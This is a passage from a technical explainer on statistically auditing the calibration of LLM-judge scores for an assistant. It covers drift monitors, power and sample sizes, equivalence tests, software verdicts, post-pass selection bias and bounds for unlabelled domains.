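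This is a problem for the shop, because it wants to detect drift. If the mean residual was zero until June and −0.06 afterwards, there is no single true value for the intervals to contain. But the alarm for zero still works. Its null hypothesis is that f has been right on average throughout, for each new reply given everything before it. While that is true, the bets are fair and the 5% limit holds. Once drift begins, the null hypothesis is false, so an alarm is correct.

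The alarm supports only the claim that f has been wrong on average at some point since monitoring began. It doesn't show when the error occurred or how large it is now, and f may be right again by the time the alarm sounds. To measure the current error, the shop needs a fresh random sample and an ordinary confidence interval. Some other confidence sequences cover the running average of the mean residual, which remains well defined under drift but reacts slowly. After 40 weeks with a mean residual of zero and four weeks at −0.10, with the same number of replies each week, the running average is only −0.009.

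Old data can also delay an alarm, because a bet of fixed size slowly shrinks the stake while f is right. With λ = −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the stake typically falls to about 0.02 after 500 labels and must then grow about a thousandfold to reach 20. With smaller bets, the stake shrinks less but also grows more slowly once f is wrong. The shop can limit this delay by starting a new game each quarter with an error rate of 1.25%, which keeps the year's total at 5%.

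A monitor also detects only the kind of drift it bets on. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models by multiplying evidence from month to month. It tests whether a model's risk estimates are correctly spread out and, by design, ignores changes in the overall level of risk. The shop's monitor bets on the mean residual instead, so it will eventually respond if every label falls by 0.05 while the scores stay the same, but it will miss errors that cancel across scores. To detect those, the shop would have to run a separate game for each score band and divide the error rate among the games.

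## What does a pass show, and how many labels does it take?

A group passes the residual test when its mean residual is too close to zero for the test to reject the null hypothesis. How close depends mainly on the number of labels. If the shop audits four policies with 50 labels each, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0125, a policy passes with any observed mean residual between about −0.07 and +0.07. Errors in that range can be several times as large as the gap between many pairs of good models.

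Correcting for multiple tests makes an audit even easier to pass. A policy whose true mean residual is −0.06 passes a 50-label audit about 44% of the time with no correction, 65% with a Bonferroni correction for four groups, and 82% with a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups.

A pass with 50 labels can mean little. Suppose half of all new policies have a mean residual of zero and the other half have −0.06. With the correction for four groups, about 99% of the first half pass, and so do 65% of the second. Policies overrated by 0.06 then make up 40% of those that pass, only slightly less than their 50% share before the audit.

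### The smallest bias a test is likely to detect

The usual way to judge an audit's sensitivity is to ask how large the true mean residual must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Call this value b and take it to be positive. The observed mean residual varies around b with a standard error of SD/√n, and the test rejects when it is more than z standard errors above zero. Here z is 1.96 for a cut-off of 0.05 and 2.50 for 0.0125. A normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean, so b has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the rejection threshold:

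b = (z + 0.84) × SD / √n.

With four groups and a standard deviation of 0.20, b is 3.34 × 0.20/√50 ≈ 0.094 for 50 labels and 0.047 for 200. Detecting a mean residual of 0.02 takes about 1,100 labels per policy. Zhang and Yang use the same formula without correcting for multiple tests, so their multiplier is 2.8 instead of 3.34.

The 50 to 200 labels per policy that Landesberg and Narayan recommend are more than enough to expose a gross failure. About ten labels would usually have exposed the misleading policy in their Arena benchmark, which had a mean residual of −0.31. But 50 labels can easily miss an error that matters. In their programming experiment, the mean residual on GPT-4o-mini's own code was −0.065, large enough to hide the whole difference between the two models. Its p-value of 0.006 implies a standard error of about 0.024. If the test used all 257 problems, the standard deviation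 was about 0.38, and an audit of 50 problems would have detected the error less than a quarter of the time.

The standard deviation in that experiment was probably so high because the labels were pass or fail. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so going from 0.20 to 0.38 multiplies that number by 3.6. Before paying for new labels, the shop can get a first estimate of the standard deviation from the cross-fitted residuals of the replies it used to fit f. If it plans to label several replies per prompt, it should multiply the number of labels by the design effect.

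More audit labels help the shop detect a change in the relation between scores and labels only up to a point, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in f. If fitting f leaves a standard error of 0.015, the smallest detectable change for a single policy stays above 2.8 × 0.015 = 0.042, however many audit replies the raters grade. To detect smaller changes, the shop has to label more replies from the base policy.

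### Showing that the error is small

The ordinary test assumes that f is right until the data contradict it. An equivalence test instead assumes that f is off by at least some margin Δ, and f passes only if the data contradict that. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, only an equivalence test or a similar method based on intervals can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

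The standard version is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. Its null hypotheses are:

- the mean residual is −Δ or lower;
- the mean residual is +Δ or higher.

The shop calculates one statistic for each:

t₁ = (ε̄ + Δ) / (s/√n) and t₂ = (Δ − ε̄) / (s/√n).

The equivalence test rejects each of its two null hypotheses at the 5% level if the statistic for that hypothesis is above about 1.65. The result counts as equivalence only if the test rejects both.

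Suppose the margin is 0.05 and an audit of 200 labels has a mean residual of −0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.0141, so t₁ is 2.5 and t₂ is 4.6. Both are above 1.65, so the shop can say that the mean residual is within 0.05 of zero. With 50 labels and the same mean and standard deviation, t₁ is 1.2 and the audit fails the equivalence test, although it passes the ordinary test, as the larger audit does.

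A confidence interval is a simpler way to carry out the same procedure. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) explains that the two tests at level α both reject exactly when the 1 − 2α confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. For 5% tests this is a 90% interval, because each test uses 5% in one tail. In the example, the interval is −0.038 to +0.008 with 200 labels and −0.062 to +0.032 with 50.

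Running two tests at 5% doesn't call for a correction, because at most one of the two null hypotheses is true: the mean residual can't be below −0.05 and above +0.05 at once. The shop falsely claims equivalence only if it rejects the true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023), which deals with showing that two versions of a drug are interchangeable, proves that the combined procedure's error rate is exactly α in the worst case.

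A team can run the ordinary test and the equivalence test on the same labels, because they answer different questions. These invented audits all have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 0.05:

| Labels | Mean residual | 90% interval | Zero rejected at 5%? | Equivalent? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.005 | −0.02 to +0.01 | No | Yes | Any error is small |
| 400 | −0.025 | −0.04 to −0.01 | Yes | Yes | There is an error, but it is small |
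| 200 | −0.080 | −0.10 to −0.06 | Yes | No | The error is too large |
| 100 | −0.060 | −0.09 to −0.03 | Yes | No | There is an error, and it may be too large |
| 50 | −0.020 | −0.07 to +0.03 | No | No | Too few labels to tell |

The ordinary test can be misleading as a gate. It fails the policy audited with 400 labels (mean residual −0.025), whose error is known to be small, and passes the one audited with 50 labels (mean residual −0.020), about which the shop knows very little.

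### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on the decision that the audit informs. Suppose the shop will launch a new version if its predicted average is at least 0.04 higher than the current version's. If f overrates the new version by 0.04, the improvement may not exist, so a margin of 0.05 would be useless and 0.02 would be reasonable. The *CJE* software reports how large a calibration error would erase the difference between two policies. In its introductory example, a candidate has an estimated average of 0.824 and the production version has 0.786, and a calibration shift of −0.0378 brings the difference to zero.

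*baymedr* (2019), which presents software for equivalence and related designs, stresses that researchers should fix the margin before they analyse the data. Otherwise, a team that sees an interval of −0.06 to +0.03 will be tempted to choose a margin of 0.07 so that the model passes.

When there is no agreed margin, Zhang and Yang report the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval, but they call it an exclusion bound and don't claim equivalence. In one comparison with Mistral models, the estimate was −0.08 standard deviations and the bound was ±0.43. They considered this inconclusive because nobody would have called 0.43 negligible in advance. An exclusion bound is a good default for an audit report because readers can compare it with the error they are willing to accept.

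A newer approach allows the margin to depend on the data. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) replaces p-values with e-values. These work like the stakes in the betting test, so a large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. For a mean, the method calculates one e-value against each of the two null hypotheses and keeps the smaller, because equivalence needs evidence against both. It can also plot the margin that the data support at each error rate.

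### How many labels an equivalence test takes

If the true mean residual is zero, the equivalence test succeeds when the observed mean is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both margins. To have an 80% chance of this, the shop can allow a 10% chance of missing on each side, which requires another 1.28 standard errors. The number of labels is therefore

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × SD / Δ)².

The table compares this with the number the ordinary test needs to detect a mean residual of the same size. All figures are for 80% power and a standard deviation of 0.20.

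| Bias or margin | Ordinary test, one group | Ordinary test, each of four groups with Bonferroni | Equivalence test, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 45 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 126 | 178 | 137 |
| 0.03 | 349 | 496 | 381 |
| 0.02 | 785 | 1,115 | 857 |

An equivalence test needs only slightly more labels than an ordinary test with enough power to be worth running, but the two can give different results in a small audit. With 50 labels and a margin of 0.05, a perfectly calibrated policy has less than a 10% chance of passing the equivalence test, compared with a 95% chance of passing the ordinary one. With 200 labels, its chance of passing the equivalence test rises to 94%. Only the upper end of Landesberg and Narayan's range is therefore adequate for a margin of 0.05.

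These figures are somewhat optimistic, because f is rarely exactly right. If the true mean residual is 0.02, showing that it is below 0.05 takes about 275 labels instead of 137. If it is 0.05 or more, f should fail the test however many labels are used.

The shop needs fewer labels if it is only concerned about overrating a policy. It then only has to reject the hypothesis that the mean residual is −0.05 or lower, which takes about 99 labels. This one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test. It suits a launch decision, where an unexpectedly good assistant does no harm, but not a comparison between two new policies, where underrating one means favoring the other.

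### Claiming that every group is equivalent

Suppose a team wants to reuse f for four policies and will claim that all four mean residuals are within the margin only if every policy passes its equivalence test. It can run each test at the 5% level with no Bonferroni correction. If the claim is false, at least one policy is outside its margin, and that policy has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of making a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however many other policies there are and however the tests depend on each other. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the same argument explains why the two one-sided tests needed no correction.

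Requiring every group to pass leaves the cut-off for each test unchanged, but it raises the number of labels needed. Suppose a team tests four policies on which the reward model is perfectly calibrated, with 137 labels for each. Each test has an 80% chance of passing, but if the tests are independent, all four pass only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. With 20 policies, the chance is about 1%. For an 80% chance that every test passes, the team needs about 204 labels per policy for four policies and about 280 per policy for 20.

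The argument covers only the claim about the whole list. Suppose the team tests 20 domains, finds equivalence in 13 and announces that f is safe to use in those 13. If every domain had a mean residual exactly at the margin, we would still expect one to pass by luck, and the team would be selecting it after seeing the results. A team that announces whichever groups pass therefore needs to apply a correction such as Holm's to the equivalence p-values. The p-value for one group is the larger of its two one-sided p-values. Here a stricter cut-off makes passing harder, as it should.

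### Verdicts in the CJE software

The sample audit with 48 labels had an interval of −0.05 to +0.06 and received the verdict PASS. In the accompanying text, Landesberg and Narayan told users, "PASS means your calibration is still valid." If the interval was a 95% interval, the exclusion bound is about 0.053, and it would have been more accurate to say that the mean residual is probably no more than about 0.05 in either direction.

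Version 0.11 of *CJE* has five verdicts: PASS, FAIL, INCONCLUSIVE, NOT_GRADED and NOT_CHECKED. A policy that reuses another policy's calibration is NOT_CHECKED until someone runs an optional audit with held-out labels. The main documentation refers users to a separate diagnostics guide for the verdicts' exact meanings. The earlier instructions mentioned only PASS and FAIL. Adding INCONCLUSIVE is an improvement, whatever its exact rule, because many small audits justify neither of those verdicts.

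A team that writes its own rule could use PASS when the 90% interval is entirely inside the margins, FAIL when it is entirely outside them, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise. After an inconclusive audit, the team needs to collect more labels or make a weaker claim. It should plan any extra labels in advance, because adding labels until the interval fits is another form of repeated looking.

The NOT_CHECKED label matters because an unaudited policy can look more precisely measured than an audited one. In the software's example, ten of the production version's 20 replies have labels and none of the candidate's do, yet the candidate's interval (0.766 to 0.882) is narrower than the production version's (0.696 to 0.876). The candidate's interval doesn't account for the possibility that the calibration is wrong for the candidate. Even if the interval for the difference between the two excluded zero, the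 software would report no winner ready for a decision.

For a policy in this position, the documentation suggests labelling at least 20 random responses or running a held-out audit, and it includes a tool for planning the size of the audit. Twenty labels are enough to start measuring the candidate directly, but too few for a good audit. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.20, an audit with 20 labels reaches 80% power only when the mean residual is about 0.125 or more, which is over three times the error that would erase the difference in the example.

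### A certificate that can only reject

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* offers a different guarantee, a lower bound on the calibration error in a new domain. If the bound is above a tolerance such as 0.10, the team can reject the calibration with 95% confidence. If it is below the tolerance, the team still can't tell whether the calibration holds.

The bound starts with the difference in accuracy between the original and the new domain. It subtracts the size of the shift in the average prediction, because a calibration that has adjusted to the lower accuracy isn't wrong, and then the size of the mean residual in the original domain. Finally it subtracts an allowance for chance, 4εₛ + 2εₜ, where εₛ belongs to the original domain and εₜ to the new one. Each has the form

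ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/0.05) / (2n)),

with K the number of calibration functions under test and n the number of audit labels in that domain.

The study tested six functions. With 16 labels in each domain, ε is about 0.44, so the total allowance is 2.7, which is more than the maximum possible difference of 1 between two accuracies. The certificate therefore couldn't reject anything, and the bound was zero in all 2,688 real audits. In simulations based on the same records, the certificate detected none of the harmful transfers with 256 labels, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. Even with 1,024 labels, the allowance is 0.33, so the certificate can reject at a tolerance of 0.10 only if the accuracy gap exceeds the other two terms by at least 0.43.

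Several choices make the bound this weak. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread of values and ignores the spread in the data. A union bound covers every average for all six functions at once. The bound also estimates the new domain's error indirectly, through the accuracy gap, so it has to allow for chance errors in both domains. The new domain's labels could have estimated its mean residual directly. With 1,024 labels and a standard deviation of 0.45, an observed mean residual of about 0.14 would be enough for a t-test corrected for six functions to show that the true mean exceeds 0.10. In the simulations, the certificate's bounds were valid in 100% of runs when 95% would have been enough, which confirms that it is overcautious.

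A more efficient test of the mean would still miss some harmful transfers, because errors at different scores can cancel. The guarantee is useful to a team that must avoid false rejections with small samples and can't rely on a normal approximation. But at the sample sizes most teams can afford, the certificate will almost never reject, and the study recommends using a small number of labels to refit the calibration.

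### Estimates reported after a pass

Landesberg and Narayan's rule is to reuse the calibration if it passes the test, and to recalibrate or withhold the average if it fails. The test result therefore determines which averages are reported and how they are calibrated, and this selection can distort the reported averages.

Economists face this problem with pre-trend tests. To estimate the effect of a new law, they often compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted it and in places that didn't, assuming the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. They commonly test whether the two moved in parallel before the law, and go ahead if the test finds no difference. Jonathan Roth's *Pretest with Caution* (2022) shows that these tests often have low power, and that estimates that pass them can be more biased than estimates from studies that ran no test. The bias can be larger because the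 same noise affects the test and the estimate, so chance fluctuations that hide a difference in trends can also push the estimate away from the truth.

The shop's average prediction is less exposed to this distortion because it doesn't use the audit labels. If f overrates a policy by 0.05, the average prediction is 0.05 too high whether the audit passes or fails. But the distortion appears if the shop uses the audit labels twice, first to decide whether the policy passes and then to correct its average.

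With 100 labels, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a cut-off of 0.05, a policy with a true mean residual of −0.05 passes about 29% of the time. It passes only when the observed mean residual is close to zero by chance, and the observed value averages −0.027 in those audits. Correcting the estimate by that value leaves it 0.023 too high on average. When the policy fails, the observed mean residual averages −0.060, and the corrected estimate is on average 0.010 too low. These errors average to zero over all audits, so the correction is unbiased if the shop applies it every time, but biased if the shop reports the result only after a pass.

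The remedy is to choose the estimate before the audit. Whether or not the model passes, the shop can report the average prediction plus the mean audit residual, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in both, and give the test result alongside it. This interval is wider than one for the average prediction alone because a pass doesn't remove the uncertainty in the mean residual.

Repeating a failed audit until it passes produces a stronger form of the same bias. If the shop leaves f unchanged, draws 100 fresh labels after each failure and stops at the first pass, the policy with a mean residual of −0.05 will pass within three attempts about 65% of the time. Pooling the labels from all three attempts would make the error easier to detect, because with 300 labels the standard error is 0.0115 and the true mean residual is more than four standard errors from zero.

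## What can be concluded when only some domains have labels?

Suppose the shop has audit labels for questions about parcels, returns and billing, which make up 70% of its traffic. It has none for German replies (20%), because its raters read only English, and none for warranty disputes (10%), because only a lawyer could grade them. Testing f in the three labelled domains only partly tests the claim that f is right on average in all five.

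If f fails in returns after a correction for three tests, the claim about all five domains is false, whatever the mean residual in German. Passing in all three labeled domains would leave the claim open, mainly because the other two domains have no labels rather than because small audits have low power. Even if the shop labeled every reply in the three domains and found a mean residual of exactly zero in each, the German mean residual could still be anything the scale allows.

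*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a classifier whose good record is badly misleading. It uses a clue that is almost always reliable in the two domains with data, where the classifier's error rates are 1% and 4%. In the new domain the clue is pure noise, and the error rate is 49%. Another classifier uses a different clue and has error rates of 3%, 5% and 4% across the three domains. A tester could not have determined from the first two domains which classifier to trust in the third.

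### Why unlabelled replies can't settle the question

The shop has plenty of German replies with scores, but no labels for them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that no procedure can guarantee calibration in a new domain using only unlabelled data from that domain and labelled data from others, without an assumption that restricts how labels relate to scores and features.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In both, every case in the new domain has the same features and the same score. In world A, a quarter of the answers are correct, and in world B, three quarters are. The labelled data from other domains and the unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, so any procedure must return the same prediction q. Its error is |q − 0.25| in A and |q − 0.75| in B. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. Predicting 0.5 achieves this minimum, with an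 error of 0.25 in each world.

Every case gets the same prediction, so the calibration error here equals the size of the mean residual, and the result also applies to mean transport. The guaranteed error of 0.25 depends on the choice of worlds. It would be 0.5 if every answer were wrong in A and right in B.

The same problem arises with more realistic data. Suppose the earlier judge, which only answers "good" or "bad", calls 68% of the German replies good. If each verdict is as likely to be correct as it was for the base policy, 61% of the German replies are good. If instead the judge's error rates on good replies and on bad replies are the same as before, 80% are good. Both answers fit everything the shop has observed.

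*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version for classifiers. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new domain is identifiable only when the data and the assumptions together determine how labels depend on inputs there. No single method works for both kinds of shift in the example above. Garg and colleagues also propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy in the new domain. On standard vision and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues say that the method must still fail on some shifts, and unlabelled data alone can't show whether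 the next shift is one of them.

### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the unlabelled domains, the shop can still use the fact that labels lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the true average label in the labelled domains is 0.60, and f predicts an average of 0.70 in the others. The predicted overall average is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63.

The true overall average would be 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 if every unlabelled reply deserved a 0, and 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72 if every one deserved a 1, so it lies between these two values. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) calls such bounds an analogue of Manski bounds, which are named after the economist Charles Manski.

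The width of the range, 0.30, is the unlabelled share of traffic. More labels for parcels would reduce the sampling error at each end but would not change the 0.30. For example, if the 95% interval for the labelled average ran from 0.57 to 0.63, the range for the overall average would be about 0.40 to 0.74. Even with unlimited labels in the labelled domains, the range would still run from 0.42 to 0.72.

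Ameur and colleagues derive the same kind of range for AI agents. They correct a judge's verdicts using its error rates for each type of trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps an agent takes. The correction doesn't work for types that the calibration data don't cover. If the covered types contribute ν to the success rate and the uncovered types make up a share ρ of episodes, the success rate lies in [ν, ν + ρ]. The shop's range has the same form, with ν = 0.42 and ρ = 0.30, but Ameur and colleagues also have to assume that the judge's error rates on a given type are the same for every agent.

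In the worked example, the success rate would be ν = 0.445 if the agent had failed every uncovered episode. Uncovered episodes make up ρ = 0.20 of the total, so the success rate is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate, 0.525, is within this range. Extrapolating the judge's error rates from short trajectories gives 0.431, which is impossible because it is below the lower bound.

Ranges this wide rarely show which of two versions is better. If two versions of the assistant each have 30% of their traffic unlabelled, the shop can be sure that A is better only if A's average in the labelled domains is higher by more than 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. Comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead can give the wrong order. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with midpoints displaced by 0.025 in alternating directions, and ranking by midpoint never recovered the full order in 1,000 runs. Their alternative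 gives each agent a range of ranks and puts one agent above another only if their intervals don't overlap. The ranges of ranks contained all the true ranks in every run.

### Limiting how far the domains can differ

In the worst case, every German reply is worthless, which is implausible. A more moderate assumption limits the difference between labelled and unlabelled domains without setting it to zero. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a bounded-variation assumption. The assumption usually limits the difference between average outcomes, but the shop can apply it to mean residuals because f already accounts for differences in the scores.

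*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) advises researchers to show how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For the shop, with f right on average in the labelled domains, that gives:

| Assumption about the unlabelled 30% | Average label there | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| The average label is at least 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
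| The mean residual is within 0.10 of zero | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| The mean residual is within 0.05 of zero | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.615 to 0.645 |
| The mean residual is zero | 0.70 | 0.63 |

A reader who rejects the last row can use whichever earlier row seems credible. The shop can also calculate how large an error would change its decision. If it will keep the assistant only when the overall average is at least 0.60, the decision to keep it stands unless f overrates the unlabelled replies by more than 0.10.

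Justifying the limit is the hard part. Three labelled domains with mean residuals between −0.03 and +0.04 suggest that large errors are uncommon, but they can't rule out a large error in German. Specific knowledge, such as results for the same judge on German text elsewhere, is more persuasive.

Combining several limits can narrow the range of possible values or show that an assumption is wrong. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes how Manski and Pepper limited changes over time, differences between groups, and differences between the groups' changes. Suppose a temp graded some German replies last quarter and their mean residual was −0.02. If the shop assumes that the German mean has moved by at most 0.03 since then, it is now between −0.05 and +0.01. If returns have a mean residual of −0.08 this quarter, and the shop assumes that the German mean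 is within 0.05 of that, it is between −0.13 and −0.03. Together, the two assumptions leave a range of −0.05 to −0.03. If the shop had instead assumed that the German mean was within 0.02 of the mean for returns, the ranges would not overlap, and at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong.

### Reweighting the labelled replies

A stronger assumption is that replies with the same observed features and score have the same average label in every domain. Any difference in the mean residual then comes from the mix of replies, and the shop can correct for it by reweighting. If w(x) is the share of replies of kind x in the unlabelled domain divided by their share in the labelled ones, then

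E[Y − f | unlabelled] = E[w(x) × (Y − f) | labelled].

In the earlier example, f was 0.10 too low for short replies and 0.10 too high for long ones, and the errors canceled because half the replies were long. Suppose this is true of the labelled domains, but 80% of German replies are long. Long replies then get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and short ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted mean residual is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.10 = −0.06. The shop can therefore conclude, without any German labels, that f probably overrates the German replies.

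The calculation depends on the assumption that long German replies have the same average residual as long English ones. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that assumptions of this kind cannot be verified in practice. The shop can, however, test the method by hiding the labels for returns, predicting the mean residual there from parcels and billing, and comparing the prediction with the actual mean. A large error is a good reason to drop the method, but an accurate prediction only shows that it worked in one more labelled domain.

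Reweighting also needs overlap, because no weight can represent a kind of reply that the labelled data don't contain. Overlap is easier to check because checking it doesn't require labels. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a classifier predicted which of two domains a question came from, using the question's words. In the median case it separated the domains perfectly, leaving no overlap for reweighting to use. The prediction error, measured as the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.362 with or without weights. The method did work in a simulation with overlapping domains and a known shift, where weighting cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as low as with the exact weights.

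The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common diagnostic, but it did not reveal this failure. It is low when a few replies carry most of the weight. Here it was 23.9 out of 24, which looks ideal, because the researchers had capped the largest weights, as is usual, and the resulting weights were nearly equal. The weighted sample was therefore almost the same as the unweighted one and no closer to the new domain.

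The two requirements are hard to meet together. *Elements of External Validity*, a study of how to generalize social science experiments, requires that a change of context affect the result only through variables the researcher has measured. Measuring more features makes this more plausible but makes overlap rarer. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 types by length, task and use of tools, and required each type to have calibration labels for at least five successes and five failures. With 600 labels, the types that met this minimum contained 21% of the target's episodes. With 4,800 labels, they contained 80%, and the worst-case range for the rest was still 0.20 wide.

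### If the labelled domains were a random sample

Suppose instead that the shop handles hundreds of domains, draws eight by lot and audits them. It can now say something about the domains it didn't draw. Let p be the share of all domains where f fails. The chance that eight random domains contain no failure is (1 − p)⁸. The largest p for which this is at least 5% is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

Even if f passes error-free audits in all eight domains, it could still fail in up to 31% of domains, at 95% confidence. One failure among the eight raises that limit to 47%. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 passes in a row, and ruling out 5% takes 59.

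Real audits make mistakes. If an audit detects a failing domain 80% of the time, the upper limit on the share of domains that fail, after eight passes, is 0.31/0.8 ≈ 39%. The limit is lower when there are few domains. With 20 domains and eight passes, at most five of the 12 untested domains fail, at roughly the same confidence. These limits apply to the share of domains, so failing domains that handle more traffic than average could affect a larger share of the traffic.

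The shop may prefer to predict the size of the error in a new domain. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes between predicting another observation for a subject already in the data and predicting one for a new subject. The second task depends on how much subjects differ, and so does the shop's. A random-effects model treats the domains' true mean residuals as draws from a normal distribution. Suppose the eight domains have so many labels that sampling error is negligible, and their mean residuals average −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% prediction interval for a ninth domain is

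−0.01 ± 2.36 × 0.03 × √(1 + 1/8),

or about −0.085 to +0.065. The confidence interval for the average over all domains is only −0.035 to +0.015, and it would be a mistake to use it for a single new domain.

Eight domains are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, but the shop can use ranks without assuming that it is. If the ninth domain's mean residual is equally likely to have any rank among the nine, it has a 2 in 9 chance of being the lowest or the highest. The range of the first eight therefore contains it only 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 39 labeled domains. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses a similar symmetry assumption, called hierarchical exchangeability, to predict a single observation from a new group.

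Predicting how well calibration will hold in a new domain requires that domain to come from the same population as the tested ones. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) makes the same point about medical studies. If researchers treat each study's effect as a fixed number unrelated to the others, they have no basis for predicting the effect in the next study.

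### Why labelled domains are rarely random

Teams label the domains where labels are easy to get, and they are easiest to get where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check code with unit tests and arithmetic against the correct number, but no comparable check exists for legal advice or a condolence message. Six of the eight domains in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* have answers that a fixed rule can check. In the other two, the labels come from word overlap, and a small language model labels the borderline cases.

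Whether an answer can be checked probably also affects how well the judge scores it. A judge can redo a sum, but for a condolence message it may have little besides tone to assess, and style biases distort scores most in such cases. Judges can also do worse on the more checkable task. Landesberg and Narayan report Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It averaged 0.41 for preferences between chat answers and 0.05 for whether code was correct. Finding that a calibration holds for code is therefore weak evidence that it holds for chat, and vice versa.

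If labelled domains are special in this way, the 31% limit is wrong. Suppose f is right in every domain with checkable answers and wrong in all the others, and half of the domains are checkable. Eight audits of checkable domains will all pass, and the shop will conclude that at most 31% of domains fail when in fact 50% do. Auditing all the checkable domains wouldn't help. The calculation is valid only if the shop picks domains at random from the full list and then pays for whatever labels those domains need, including the lawyer's.

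### Testing several candidates and keeping the survivors

Medicine has a related problem, because randomized trials often leave out some groups of patients, while observational studies cover everyone but may be biased. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Oberst and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the cancer drug carfilzomib. A 2015 trial tested a treatment containing the drug on patients whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted treatment, but no trial covered newly diagnosed patients until 2020. Observational data existed for both groups, but different analyses of the same data reached conflicting conclusions about newly diagnosed patients.

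Their method tests each observational estimate where trial results exist and uses the survivors elsewhere:

1. Compare each estimate with the trial in every group that the trial covers, using a Bonferroni correction across groups.
2. Discard any estimate that disagrees with the trial in at least one group.
3. For a group outside the trial, take the confidence intervals of all surviving estimates and report the range from the lowest end to the highest.

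The last step doesn't select a single estimate, because an estimate can pass the test without being valid. For a 95% guarantee, the method allows a 2.5% chance of discarding a good estimate and a 2.5% chance that its interval doesn't contain the true value.

The shop could do the same with several calibration functions. One might use the score alone, another the score and length, and a third a different judge. Suppose they predict averages of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.74 for the unlabelled domains, and the third fails in returns. Ignoring sampling error, the other two give a range of 0.62 to 0.70 for the unlabelled domains. The overall range is then about 0.61 to 0.63, far narrower than 0.42 to 0.72.

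The narrow range depends on the method's assumption that at least one candidate is right in every group, including groups without trial data. If the shop has only one calibration function, this assumption is the claim it wanted to test, so the method adds nothing. More candidates make the assumption more plausible only if they could fail in different ways. If every judge misreads German idioms, all the candidates may pass the test in English and still be wrong in German. The method can also discard a useful candidate, because one that is wrong in a group with trial data could still be right in the group of interest.

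### "At least r of the tested domains"

A team that wants to claim that f works in most of the domains it tested can use a partial conjunction test. According to *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022), the null hypothesis of this test is that fewer than r of m individual null hypotheses are false, so rejecting it shows that at least r are false. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses such tests to determine whether one algorithm beats another on at least a given number of datasets.

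The individual null hypotheses determine what the shop can claim. If each null hypothesis is that the mean residual is zero, a rejection shows that f is wrong in at least r domains. To show that f is acceptable in at least r domains, each null hypothesis must be that the mean residual is outside the margin, as in an equivalence test.

Suppose equivalence tests in six domains give p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.009, 0.030 and 0.20. A simple partial conjunction p-value is the r-th smallest of these times m − r + 1, where m is the number of domains. For r = 4 it is 3 × 0.009 = 0.027, and for r = 5 it is 2 × 0.030 = 0.060. At the 5% level, we can conclude that f is within the margin in at least four of the six domains. This method is valid under any dependence between the tests, but it is no improvement on Holm's method, which has the same cut-offs and also identifies which four domains they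 are.

If the domains have independent audit samples, Fisher's method can do better. The version in *Elements of External Validity* drops the r − 1 smallest p-values, adds up the logarithms of the rest, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2(m − r + 1) degrees of freedom. For r = 5, the result is −2(ln 0.030 + ln 0.20) ≈ 10.2 on four degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.037. The shop can now claim at least five of the six domains, though it can't say which is the fifth.

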